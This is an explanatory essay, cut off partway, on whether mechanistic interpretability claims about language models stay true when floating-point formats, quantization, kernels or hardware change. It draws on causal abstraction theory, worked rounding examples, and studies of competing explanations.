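# Whether Interpretability Findings Hold When the Numerical and Software Details Underneath Change

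## From machine arithmetic to behaviour: the levels at which a model can be described

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. Researchers usually treat the network as a mathematical function, a long chain of additions and multiplications on real numbers. The chip runs a program that approximates this function. The program stores each number in a fixed number of bits, rounds off whatever doesn't fit, and adds long sums in whichever order suits the hardware. The company that deploys the model often compresses its weights (the numbers set by training) to save memory.

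So an explanation can be right about one version of the program and wrong about another. How exposed it is depends on the terms it uses. "The model knows the capital of Texas" and "this activation equals 3.07" can both be true of the same network, and rounding threatens the second far more. The vocabulary in which someone makes a claim is its level of description. Five levels matter here: behaviour, circuit, feature, the network's weights and activations, and machine arithmetic. The implementation level is everything beneath the network's mathematical definition, meaning the number format, the software routines that do the arithmetic, the compiler and the chip. (A level is not a layer. Layers are the successive processing stages of the network itself, and a claim at any level can concern one layer or all of them.)

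### One prediction, five levels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin".

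That is already a claim at the level of behaviour. It concerns only inputs and outputs, so anyone with access to the model can check it without examining the model's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such checks always cover a finite set of test inputs.

At the circuit level, Lindsey and colleagues claim that the model gets to Austin in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. This claim goes beyond the behaviour, since a model that had memorised the whole sentence could give the same answer. They find evidence for the two-step route and for a parallel shortcut.

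At the feature level, the claim is that a particular group of internal units stands for Texas. This was tested by suppressing that group and switching on the group that stands for California, without changing the prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Describing weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input) requires more geometrical terms. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the running count of characters along a curved, low-dimensional shape in the space of activations, and that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, twist this shape.

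Anthropic's incident report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault at the bottom level. In December 2024 the company discovered that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable next token, even at the setting that should always pick it. The models compute these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program then ranked different tokens highest, which sometimes removed the most probable one from consideration.

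If this had happened on the Dallas prompt, the claim about behaviour would have failed, but the claims about Texas features and the two-step route would still have held, because the fault was in the code that picks a token after the network has finished. A low-level fault can therefore change behaviour without affecting the levels in between.

### The vocabulary of the middle levels

**Residual stream.** A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. Neither overwrites what is there. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out a normalisation step, as

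h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Follow the recursion back and the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Much of circuit analysis leans on this sum, because it lets a researcher credit part of the output to a single component.

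**Features.** A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. Single neurons are often unsuitable because they tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions and so must store them as overlapping directions. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict when its concept is present, and changing that activation should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The California swap tests whether changing the activation has this effect.

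**Sparse autoencoders.** To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to convert an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) uses a public SAE with 16,384 entries that reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a relative of the SAE that has 30 million features. The replacement is imperfect, so they add "error nodes" to make up the difference, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. A feature-level claim therefore depends on two programs, the model and the tool that reads it, and either can change.

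**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. The components can be attention heads and MLPs, or they can be features. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), circuit analysis aims to find a minimal subset. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces what the full model does. Some circuits are meant to cover a whole dataset of similar questions, whereas the Dallas circuit describes a single prompt. It is also one of the successes of a method that, Lindsey and colleagues report, gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

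**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run of the network into the same place in another run and measures how the output changes. Here, the first run uses the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the second uses the Dallas sentence. If the answer shifts towards Sacramento, the copied activation carried information about the state. The California swap is a similar intervention on features.

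In **ablation**, the researcher removes a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to a value resampled from other inputs. Lindsey and colleagues went further by clamping features at a negative multiple of their original value. The model named other state capitals when they inhibited the Dallas features, and produced words that weren't capitals when they inhibited the "say a capital" features.

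Patching and ablation disturb a network in different ways, which may matter when its numbers are rounded. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit paper, includes an experiment that used circuit scores to choose which components to spare from compression. Scores based on ablation tracked how much accuracy the compressed model kept (a rank correlation of 0.73), but scores based on patching did not clearly do so (0.23). The suggested reason is that setting a component to zero resembles compression error more than swapping its value does. Each correlation is based on only nine data points, so this is a hint at most.

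### How machine numbers round

Floating-point numbers are scientific notation in binary. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets how large or small a number can get, and others hold the mantissa, the significant digits. FP32 is the 32-bit format. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and mantissa. As Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but has fewer significant digits than FP16.

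| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours, 64 to 128 | Result of 100 + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000008 | about 100.199997 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 66,000 | 0.0625 | 100.1875 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.5 | 100 |

The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For BF16, Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the gap near a value w as 2 to the power ⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7. The largest power of two below 100 is 2⁶, so the gap there is 2⁻¹, or 0.5. Adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100.2, which lies between 100 and 100.5 and rounds to 100, so the 0.2 is lost. In FP16 the neighbours are 100.1875 and 100.25, so the sum rounds to 100.1875 and most of the 0.2 survives.

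The same rounding affects the residual stream. If one coordinate is 100 and an attention head adds 0.2 to it, the result in BF16 is still 100, so the head has contributed nothing to that coordinate, even though the equation for the stream includes the 0.2. If the coordinate were 1, the sum would be about 1.203 and the contribution would be kept.

The order of additions also affects the result. In BF16, (100 + 0.2) + 0.2 gives 100, because each 0.2 is too small to change the total and is rounded away. But 100 + (0.2 + 0.2) gives 100.5, because 0.4 is enough to round up to the next representable value. The exact answer is 100.4. Addition on these numbers is therefore not associative, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls the "original sin" behind outputs that vary from run to run. Parallel hardware splits long sums into pieces, and a different split changes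 the order of the additions.

The mathematician John D. Cook calls floating-point numbers a leaky abstraction. He argues that one can usually treat them as real numbers, but that the details of the format sometimes matter. He has ordinary 64-bit numbers in mind, which carry about 16 decimal digits, whereas BF16 carries between two and three. He warns most about subtracting nearly equal numbers, and the problem is much worse in BF16, where 100.4 − 100.2 comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.2. Choosing the next token also involves comparing numbers that can be nearly equal. Two candidates with scores of 20.10 and 20.15 both round to 20.125 in BF16 and tie, whereas FP32 keeps them apart. Anthropic's vanishing token came from a discrepancy of this general kind.

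Quantization goes further and stores weights in very few bits, often as small integers. The simplest scheme is round-to-nearest. Duan applies it separately to each output channel, meaning the group of weights that feeds one output of a matrix. For b bits,

step = (largest absolute weight in the channel) / (2^(b−1) − 1),

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of the step. In INT6, the six-bit version, the divisor is 31. If the largest weight is 0.31, the step is 0.01. A weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. A weight of 0.004 is 0.4 of a step and becomes 0, and a weight of 0.006 becomes 0.01. With eight bits (INT8) the step shrinks to about 0.0024 and the 0.004 survives as roughly 0.005. With four (INT4) it grows to about 0.044, and every weight smaller than about 0.022 becomes 0.

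The gaps between floating-point numbers shrink as the numbers get smaller, so BF16 can store 0.004 to within half a percent. Here the whole channel shares one step size, set by its largest weight. If the 0.31 were 0.62, every other weight in the channel would be rounded to a grid twice as coarse. More sophisticated quantizers, the best known being GPTQ and AWQ, try to limit this rounding error.

### What changes between the model studied and the model deployed

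The number format can differ even within a single project. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, commonly keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and generates text from a BF16 copy. Near a weight of 0.1, BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart and a typical update is about 0.000001, so a couple of hundred updates in the same direction must accumulate before the BF16 weight changes. Gao and Gao measured this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and found that only 0.4–0.5% of the BF16 weights changed at each step. They also report that the saved FP32 master can score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy made from it. A researcher who interprets the FP32 master could therefore be studying a model that generated none of the answers used in training.

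Another detail is the choice of quantizer, if the model is quantized. Duan's experiments convert the rounded weights back to floating point before running the model, which isolates the effect of the rounding. A real low-bit deployment usually also uses different kernels, the routines that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication.

Kernels differ between software libraries as well. Qi and colleagues point out that training and inference engines compute the same mathematical function with different kernels and different ways of splitting the work, and that an inference engine generates tokens one at a time while a training engine processes them all at once. *Relax* (2026), a report on a reinforcement-learning system, measures the difference for Qwen3-4B, with Megatron for training and SGLang for generation. In BF16, the two libraries' token log-probabilities differed by 0.0122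 on average, or about 1.2% of a token's probability. In FP16, the difference fell to 0.0016. Interpretability has the same split, since researchers tend to read activations through a research library while users get their answers from a serving engine.

Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, is easy to overlook. It varies with traffic and can change how a kernel splits up its sums. Thinking Machines, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, says this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all language-model services give different results for identical requests.

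Hardware varies too. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and says it holds them all to strict equivalence standards, but its postmortem describes a case where they differed. When its engineers fixed the vanishing-token problem in August 2025, they exposed a deeper compiler bug in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, the model in the Dallas example. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether debugging tools were enabled. That sensitivity to debugging tools should concern anyone who studies models by attaching instruments to them.

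### The question

The question of whether interpretability survives rounding is too vague to answer until we specify a claim, a change of implementation from A to B, a set of inputs, and a measurement m that bears on the claim. The claim is stable under that change, to a tolerance ε, if m differs between A and B by no more than ε on those inputs. For the behavioural claim, m might be the probability of "Austin". For the circuit, it might be how often the California swap still yields "Sacramento". For a feature, Duan uses the correlation between its activations before and after quantization, and counts the feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9. At INT6, 51.3% of the active features in Gemma-2-2B meet this threshold.

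The tolerance has a lower limit, because two runs of A that are supposed to be identical can differ if the batch size changes or a sum runs in another order. This difference is the noise floor, and a tolerance below it would require closer agreement than A has with itself.

A test at one level also can't replace a test at another. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a two-step route to Austin and a shortcut, so rounding could weaken the two-step route without changing the answer. The circuit claim would then be wrong even though the behavioural claim still passed its test. For this reason, the formal definition of causal abstraction requires more than matching outputs. Interventions on a simple model must give the same results as the matching interventions on the network.

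Researchers have only begun to study which claims stay true under which of these changes, and to what accuracy. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of mechanistic tools on quantized models as "preliminary" and notes that most existing studies cover a single behaviour, such as refusal or truthfulness.

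## The case that a good high-level explanation can ignore implementation

Converting a model from FP32 to BF16 changes almost every number inside it. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas doesn't refer to any of those numbers, so it seems that the conversion can't affect whether the claim is true. More generally, on this view, an explanation that is correct in its own terms stays correct when the number format, kernels or chip change, as long as the new program still has the parts and causal connections that the explanation refers to. Rounding might make the model perform worse, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of how the model works.

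One reason to ignore implementation is that a complete low-level description of a network explains little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single composite function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make a similar point about causes. In an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. Adding the rounding rules and the order of every sum would make this description more accurate but even harder to learn from.

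### Why lower-level details can drop out

The philosopher of science James Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, gives a condition under which a few upper-level variables can replace many lower-level ones. To explain some effect E, we intervene to fix the upper-level variables at certain values, and then intervene on the lower-level variables in ways consistent with those values. If E doesn't change, the lower-level variables are irrelevant to E conditional on the upper-level ones, and we can leave them out of the explanation.

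In a sealed box of gas, for example, the molecules cause the pressure, and speeding them up raises it. But once we fix the temperature, it makes no difference to the pressure which molecule has which speed.

The condition allows rounding to change a model's answer, but only by changing some upper-level variable. If rounding weakens the Texas features so much that the model no longer treats the state as Texas, the answer may well change, as the upper-level account predicts. If rounding leaves every variable in the account at its old value, the answer should stay the same. This makes the view much easier to test than the slogan "implementation doesn't matter".

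Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) connects conditional irrelevance to how far upper-level explanations can stand on their own. It discusses conditional irrelevance alongside proportionality, roughly the requirement that we describe a cause at the level of detail that makes a difference to the effect. Geiger and colleagues illustrate proportionality with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the target's being crimson caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, it could be misleading to say that a feature's activation of exactly 3.07 caused the model to answer "Austin" if 3.06 would have produced the same answer.

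The other half of the argument is multiple realisation, the fact that very different systems can carry out the same computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses training algorithms as an example. Programmers can implement stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps computed from samples of the data, in many ways. Adam is a more specific version with its own update schedule, and any actual run of Adam fixes further details such as the learning rate. Whatever follows from the general description alone holds for all of them.

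A description can also leave out details without being approximate. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues contrasts computer hardware, which operates on bits of memory, with the assembly code that the hardware implements. The code is less detailed but fully precise, so a programmer can ignore the voltages without introducing even a small error. In the strongest version of the view, some explanations of neural networks also leave out details and are still exact.

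### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes that claim precise. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from those of other variables. In the network the variables are neurons, and in the algorithm they might be "the state" and "the capital". An intervention overrides some of the mechanisms, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged.

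Comparing the two models takes a pair of maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Write L for the low-level model (the network), H for the high-level one (the algorithm), and Run for the state that a model ends up in. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

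for every intervention i that ω covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

Interpretability usually needs a special case, constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and a function converts each group's activations into a value of its variable. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to describe any such pairing of network and algorithm. We drop the neurons that correspond to no variable, merge each remaining group into one variable, and merge ranges of activations into single values, which is the step where rounding matters.

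An interchange intervention can test the hypothesis that a network adding three numbers a, b and c first computes S = a + b and then adds c. We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the neurons that we think hold S. We then write them over the same neurons during a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3). In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing the base input's S with the source's S = 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also return 12 if the hypothesis is correct.

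If the hypothesis is correct, the network returns 12. A result of 6, the answer for the base input, would mean those neurons didn't carry S, and 15 would mean they carried the whole sum. This is activation patching with the result predicted in advance, and the earlier Dallas and Oakland test has the same form.

A result of 12 still wouldn't show that our account is right. Suppose the network really computes b + c first, and the neurons we picked hold that sum. The source gives b + c = 11 and the base gives a = 1, so the output is again 12. The source (4, 5, 9) would separate the two accounts, because the output would still be 12 under ours but 1 + 14 = 15 under the other. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They can try every combination in a very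 small example, but can only sample for a language model. For example, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the hierarchical equality task, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the question is whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They supply code that confirms the match.

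A variable can be spread over several neurons. Suppose the adder has two hidden neurons, p = a + b + c and q = a + b − c, and copies its answer from p. The base input gives p = 6 and q = 0, and the source input gives p = 15 and q = 3. Replacing the base's S = a + b with the source's should change the answer to 12, but swapping p gives 15, swapping q gives 6, and swapping both gives 15. The network still contains S, because S = (p + q)/2 and c = (p − q)/2. If we convert to these coordinates, replace the base's S of 3 with the source's 9, keep c = 3 and convert back, we get p = 12, which the network returns.

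Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. The change of coordinates loses no information, since we can always reverse it. Trained networks seem to need this extra step. The 2025 paper reports that for a network trained on hierarchical equality, nobody found the algorithm in groups of neurons directly, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal it. (Whether the original neuron axes have a special role in trained transformers is a separate empirical question.)

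**Approximate abstraction.** An exact match either holds or fails, which is too strict for most real models. The graded version needs a measure of distance between the two results, a probability distribution that weights the interventions, and a statistic such as the average. An algorithm that meets a chosen cutoff on this score is an approximate abstraction. In Geiger and colleagues' example, the high-level model can add only multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, it adds 10 + 20 and gets 30, whereas adding first and then rounding down gives 40. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

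### What the theory requires of rounding

If τ maps two network states to the same high-level state, they must have the same high-level effects. This is conditional irrelevance again, and it means an explanation can ignore rounding errors that don't change the high-level state.

In the simplest version of the adder, one neuron holds S and another holds c. Suppose τ maps any activation from 8.5 up to 9.5 to S = 9, with similar ranges for the other whole numbers, for c and for the output. If c is 3 and rounding moves S from 9 to 9.2, τ still maps S to 9. The output becomes 12.2, which τ maps to 12, so the error changes no value in the algorithm. But if S comes out at 9.4 and c at 3.4, τ still maps them to the correct values, 9 and 3, while their sum, 12.8, maps to 13 instead of 12.

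The ranges were too wide. If we allow S and c an error of 0.2 each and the final addition another 0.05, the output is off by at most 0.45, and τ always maps it to the correct value. The account is then exact for any number format, kernel or chip that keeps the errors within these limits. It can ignore implementation because somebody checked the size of the errors.

Rounding can also merge states that the algorithm needs to keep apart. BF16 stores every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 it stores only the even ones. If a = 200, then b = 100 and b = 101 both leave the value 300 in the neuron that holds S, because 301 rounds to 300. The algorithm needs S to be 300 in one case and 301 in the other. Geiger and colleagues note that when two inputs produce the same internal state but call for different high-level values, the abstraction relation doesn't hold. So the account of the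 adder is exact for (1, 2, 3) and wrong for (200, 101, 1), on the same chip and in the same format. (BF16 gives 300 for the second sum, and the right answer is 302.)

Even the handcrafted equality network has a weak spot of this sort. Its output depends on the quantity

||a − b| − |c − d|| − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|,

where a, b, c and d now stand for the four shapes, coded as numbers, and ε is a small constant. When exactly one pair matches, this comes to ε times the difference within the other pair, which is a small positive number. Otherwise it should be zero or negative. In the simplified network of the 2025 paper, 1 − ε is 0.99, and an output of zero or less means that the two pairs show the same relation. BF16 stores 0.99 as roughly 0.988, which does no harm. Had the designers picked 0.999, BF16 would have stored it as exactly 1. The small positive number would have become zero,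 and the network would have reported the same relation for every input. The proof that the network implements the algorithm would have remained valid, but only for a network of real numbers.

I think the best argument for ignoring implementation is that an algorithm can be an exact abstraction of the rounded program directly, without going through the network's real-number equations. Exact transformations do chain together, so if the chip realised the equations and the equations realised the algorithm, the chip would realise the algorithm. Rounding breaks the first link, since the rounded program doesn't match the equations, but the algorithm doesn't need that link. For example, an FP32 adder that stores S as 9.0001 and a BF16 adder that stores it as 9 disagree with each other, and perhaps both disagree with the equations, but each exactly realises "compute a + b, then add c". An explanation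 at the level of the algorithm can therefore be safer than one at the level of weights and activations, even though researchers usually reach the algorithm by studying the activations.

### One network, many passing accounts

The reply assumes that there is one correct algorithm that rounding could preserve. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so an explanation has to identify which gates this network uses and where they are.

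Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches researchers use to find explanations, starting from the network and starting from the algorithm. Starting from the network, they enumerated its circuits and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that consistently fit the activations, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to match the intermediate gates to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where those gates are.

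Larger networks had more competing explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 perfect placements. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the denser circuits to keep the search manageable.

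These are toy networks, and there is some evidence that richer training reduces the number of valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model learns far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They can't say how many the whole network has, but the total is at least 3,209 if its first half contains any valid circuit. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should have to show why, which seems right.

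Rival explanations divide up the activations differently, so a rounding error that is harmless under one may matter under another. One explanation may map a neuron's value of 0.4 to 0, another may map it to 1, and a third may leave that neuron out. Showing that one of 45,500 explanations survives a change of number format therefore tells a researcher very little about the others that passed the same tests.

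### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Another problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map that changes a layer's coordinates to be a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

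The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must lead to different internal states in every layer, and every layer must have some state that produces each possible output. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. The result holds because, if every input produces a distinct hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can turn those states into whatever variables the algorithm uses.

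Floating-point rounding can break the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely satisfy it at initialisation, but their proof treats weights and activations as real numbers. In a rounded network, two inputs can collapse into one state, as 300 and 301 did above. This does little to limit the theorem in practice, though, because their experiments ran on real hardware and the results were much as the theorem would suggest.

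Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to align a network with an algorithm, and measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples. On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task where the model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to supply "Juana". The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm. The alignment was perfect at every model size when the weights were random.

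An untrained model can't be carrying out the algorithm in any meaningful sense. Most likely, its hidden states still contain the input, and the map, which gradient descent trained to reproduce the algorithm's outputs, does the remaining computation.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object in the equality task and then works out the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information does seem to be present in the network. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, interpret the difficulty as a sign of how contorted the required maps are. They also connect the theorem to a decades-old argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of "implements", almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The new result is a stronger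 version of that argument.

If any map between a network and an explanation is allowed, the claim that the explanation is independent of implementation is trivially true. Suppose we quantize a model and the old map stops working. We can fit a new one, and the explanation will appear to still hold. But it would also appear to hold if we replaced the whole network with a random one. A test of stability therefore has to keep the map fixed, or allow only small, specified changes to it.

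### What defenders can say

One answer is to restrict the maps, most often to linear ones. The Pythia results give this some support. For the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose with the model's performance on the task. A map with eight nonlinear layers was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy barely depended on whether the model had learned the task.

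Rounding error is another reason to prefer rotations. Rotations preserve distances, so an error in the activations stays the same size in the new coordinates. A convoluted map can turn a tiny error into a large one, which would make the explanation fragile even if the network isn't.

Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned representations that are clearly nonlinear. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, but this is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked with tools that could find one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

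Another answer is to accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If we want an explanation in order to predict or control a model, we may not care whether it is the only one. Geiger and colleagues largely take this position in the 2025 paper. They accept even the contorted cases as genuine implementations, because each map shows how to manipulate the network in the algorithm's terms, and they add that a true claim of implementation may explain little. This position is consistent, but it gives up most of the original view's appeal. Someone who asks whether a safety-relevant circuit still exists after quantization wants to know about the mechanism the model uses, so it is a weak answer to say that one of the many available descriptions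 still fits.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than another. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and in combining several criteria, including invariance under changes that shouldn't matter. Invariance to number format would be one example.

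The most convincing reply is to test the map's predictions on cases that played no part in finding it. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If she compares the pairs as the algorithm does, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up and down. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict the model's answers on altered versions of a task, where other prediction methods could fail. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a perfect map exists for a given network and algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that the map will predict new cases. They describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting.

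A change of implementation can provide new cases for testing an explanation. A researcher could fit the map for the adder on an FP32 network, freeze it, and repeat the swap of S on an INT4 copy of the network, using inputs that weren't used to fit the map. The explanation predicts 12 for the original pair and a specific number for every other pair. It is independent of that particular change if the frozen map produces those numbers, but not if the map has to be refitted first.

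## The case that implementation details leak into the explanation

The program that answers "Austin" does rounded arithmetic. On the opposing view, an explanation has to be true of this program, and the network's equations are only a model of it, much as a frictionless pulley is a model of a real one. The equations are usually a very good model, but we can't tell from them where they stop being accurate, so anything we derive from them is a hypothesis about the program until someone checks it.

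*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network f(x; θ), with input x and real-valued parameters θ, from the deployed network r(x; θ, E), where E covers the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations and the order of operations. The paper calls the deployed model "a fundamentally different mathematical object". The function r accepts only inputs that the format can represent, and its outputs generally differ from those of f. If the order of operations varies from run to run, the value of r is the set of outputs that could occur for a given input.

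An algorithm can be an exact abstraction of the rounded program itself, so rounding does not rule out high-level explanations. But the methods researchers use to find the algorithm rely on the algebra of real numbers. For example, they credit parts of an output to attention heads because the residual stream is a sum, multiply weight matrices together to see what two layers do jointly, and use gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation. Where the program does not follow that algebra, the explanation can be wrong even if every step of the derivation is algebraically correct.

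### A linear network that computes a nonlinear function

The clearest demonstration is OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). The layers of a deep linear network only multiply by weights and add constants. In exact arithmetic, they are equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. Ordinary networks avoid this by putting a nonlinear function between the layers, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

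The demonstration relies on how FP32 behaves very close to zero. The smallest normal FP32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Call it min. The next number above min is only about 10⁻⁴⁵ away, but between min and zero there is nothing unless the hardware uses denormal numbers, a special set that fills the gap. TensorFlow, the software library that OpenAI used, had denormals switched off for everything except matrix multiplication. Any other operation whose result came out smaller than min returned zero. This is underflow, and it breaks the rule that lets us multiply out brackets. Take a = 0.4 × min, b = 0.5 × min and c = 1/min:

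(a + b) × c = 0 × c = 0, because a + b is 0.9 × min, which underflows to zero.

a × c + b × c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

In the second line, the multiplication raises each number well above min before the addition. (The example assumes that the software reads a and b correctly and flushes only the results of operations.) The order of addition also matters. The exact sum of 2.5 × min, −1.6 × min and min is 1.9 × min. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0.9 × min, which becomes zero, so the total is min. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 × min, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 × min.

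OpenAI's network classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs. The code divides the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵ and multiplies the final output by 2¹²⁵, with the constants in between scaled to match, so the scaling cancels in exact arithmetic. But a first-layer value of 1 becomes 2⁻¹²⁵, which is twice min, so any first-layer value smaller than 0.5 in magnitude falls below min and becomes zero. The division therefore acts as a threshold, which is the kind of nonlinear function a deep network needs.

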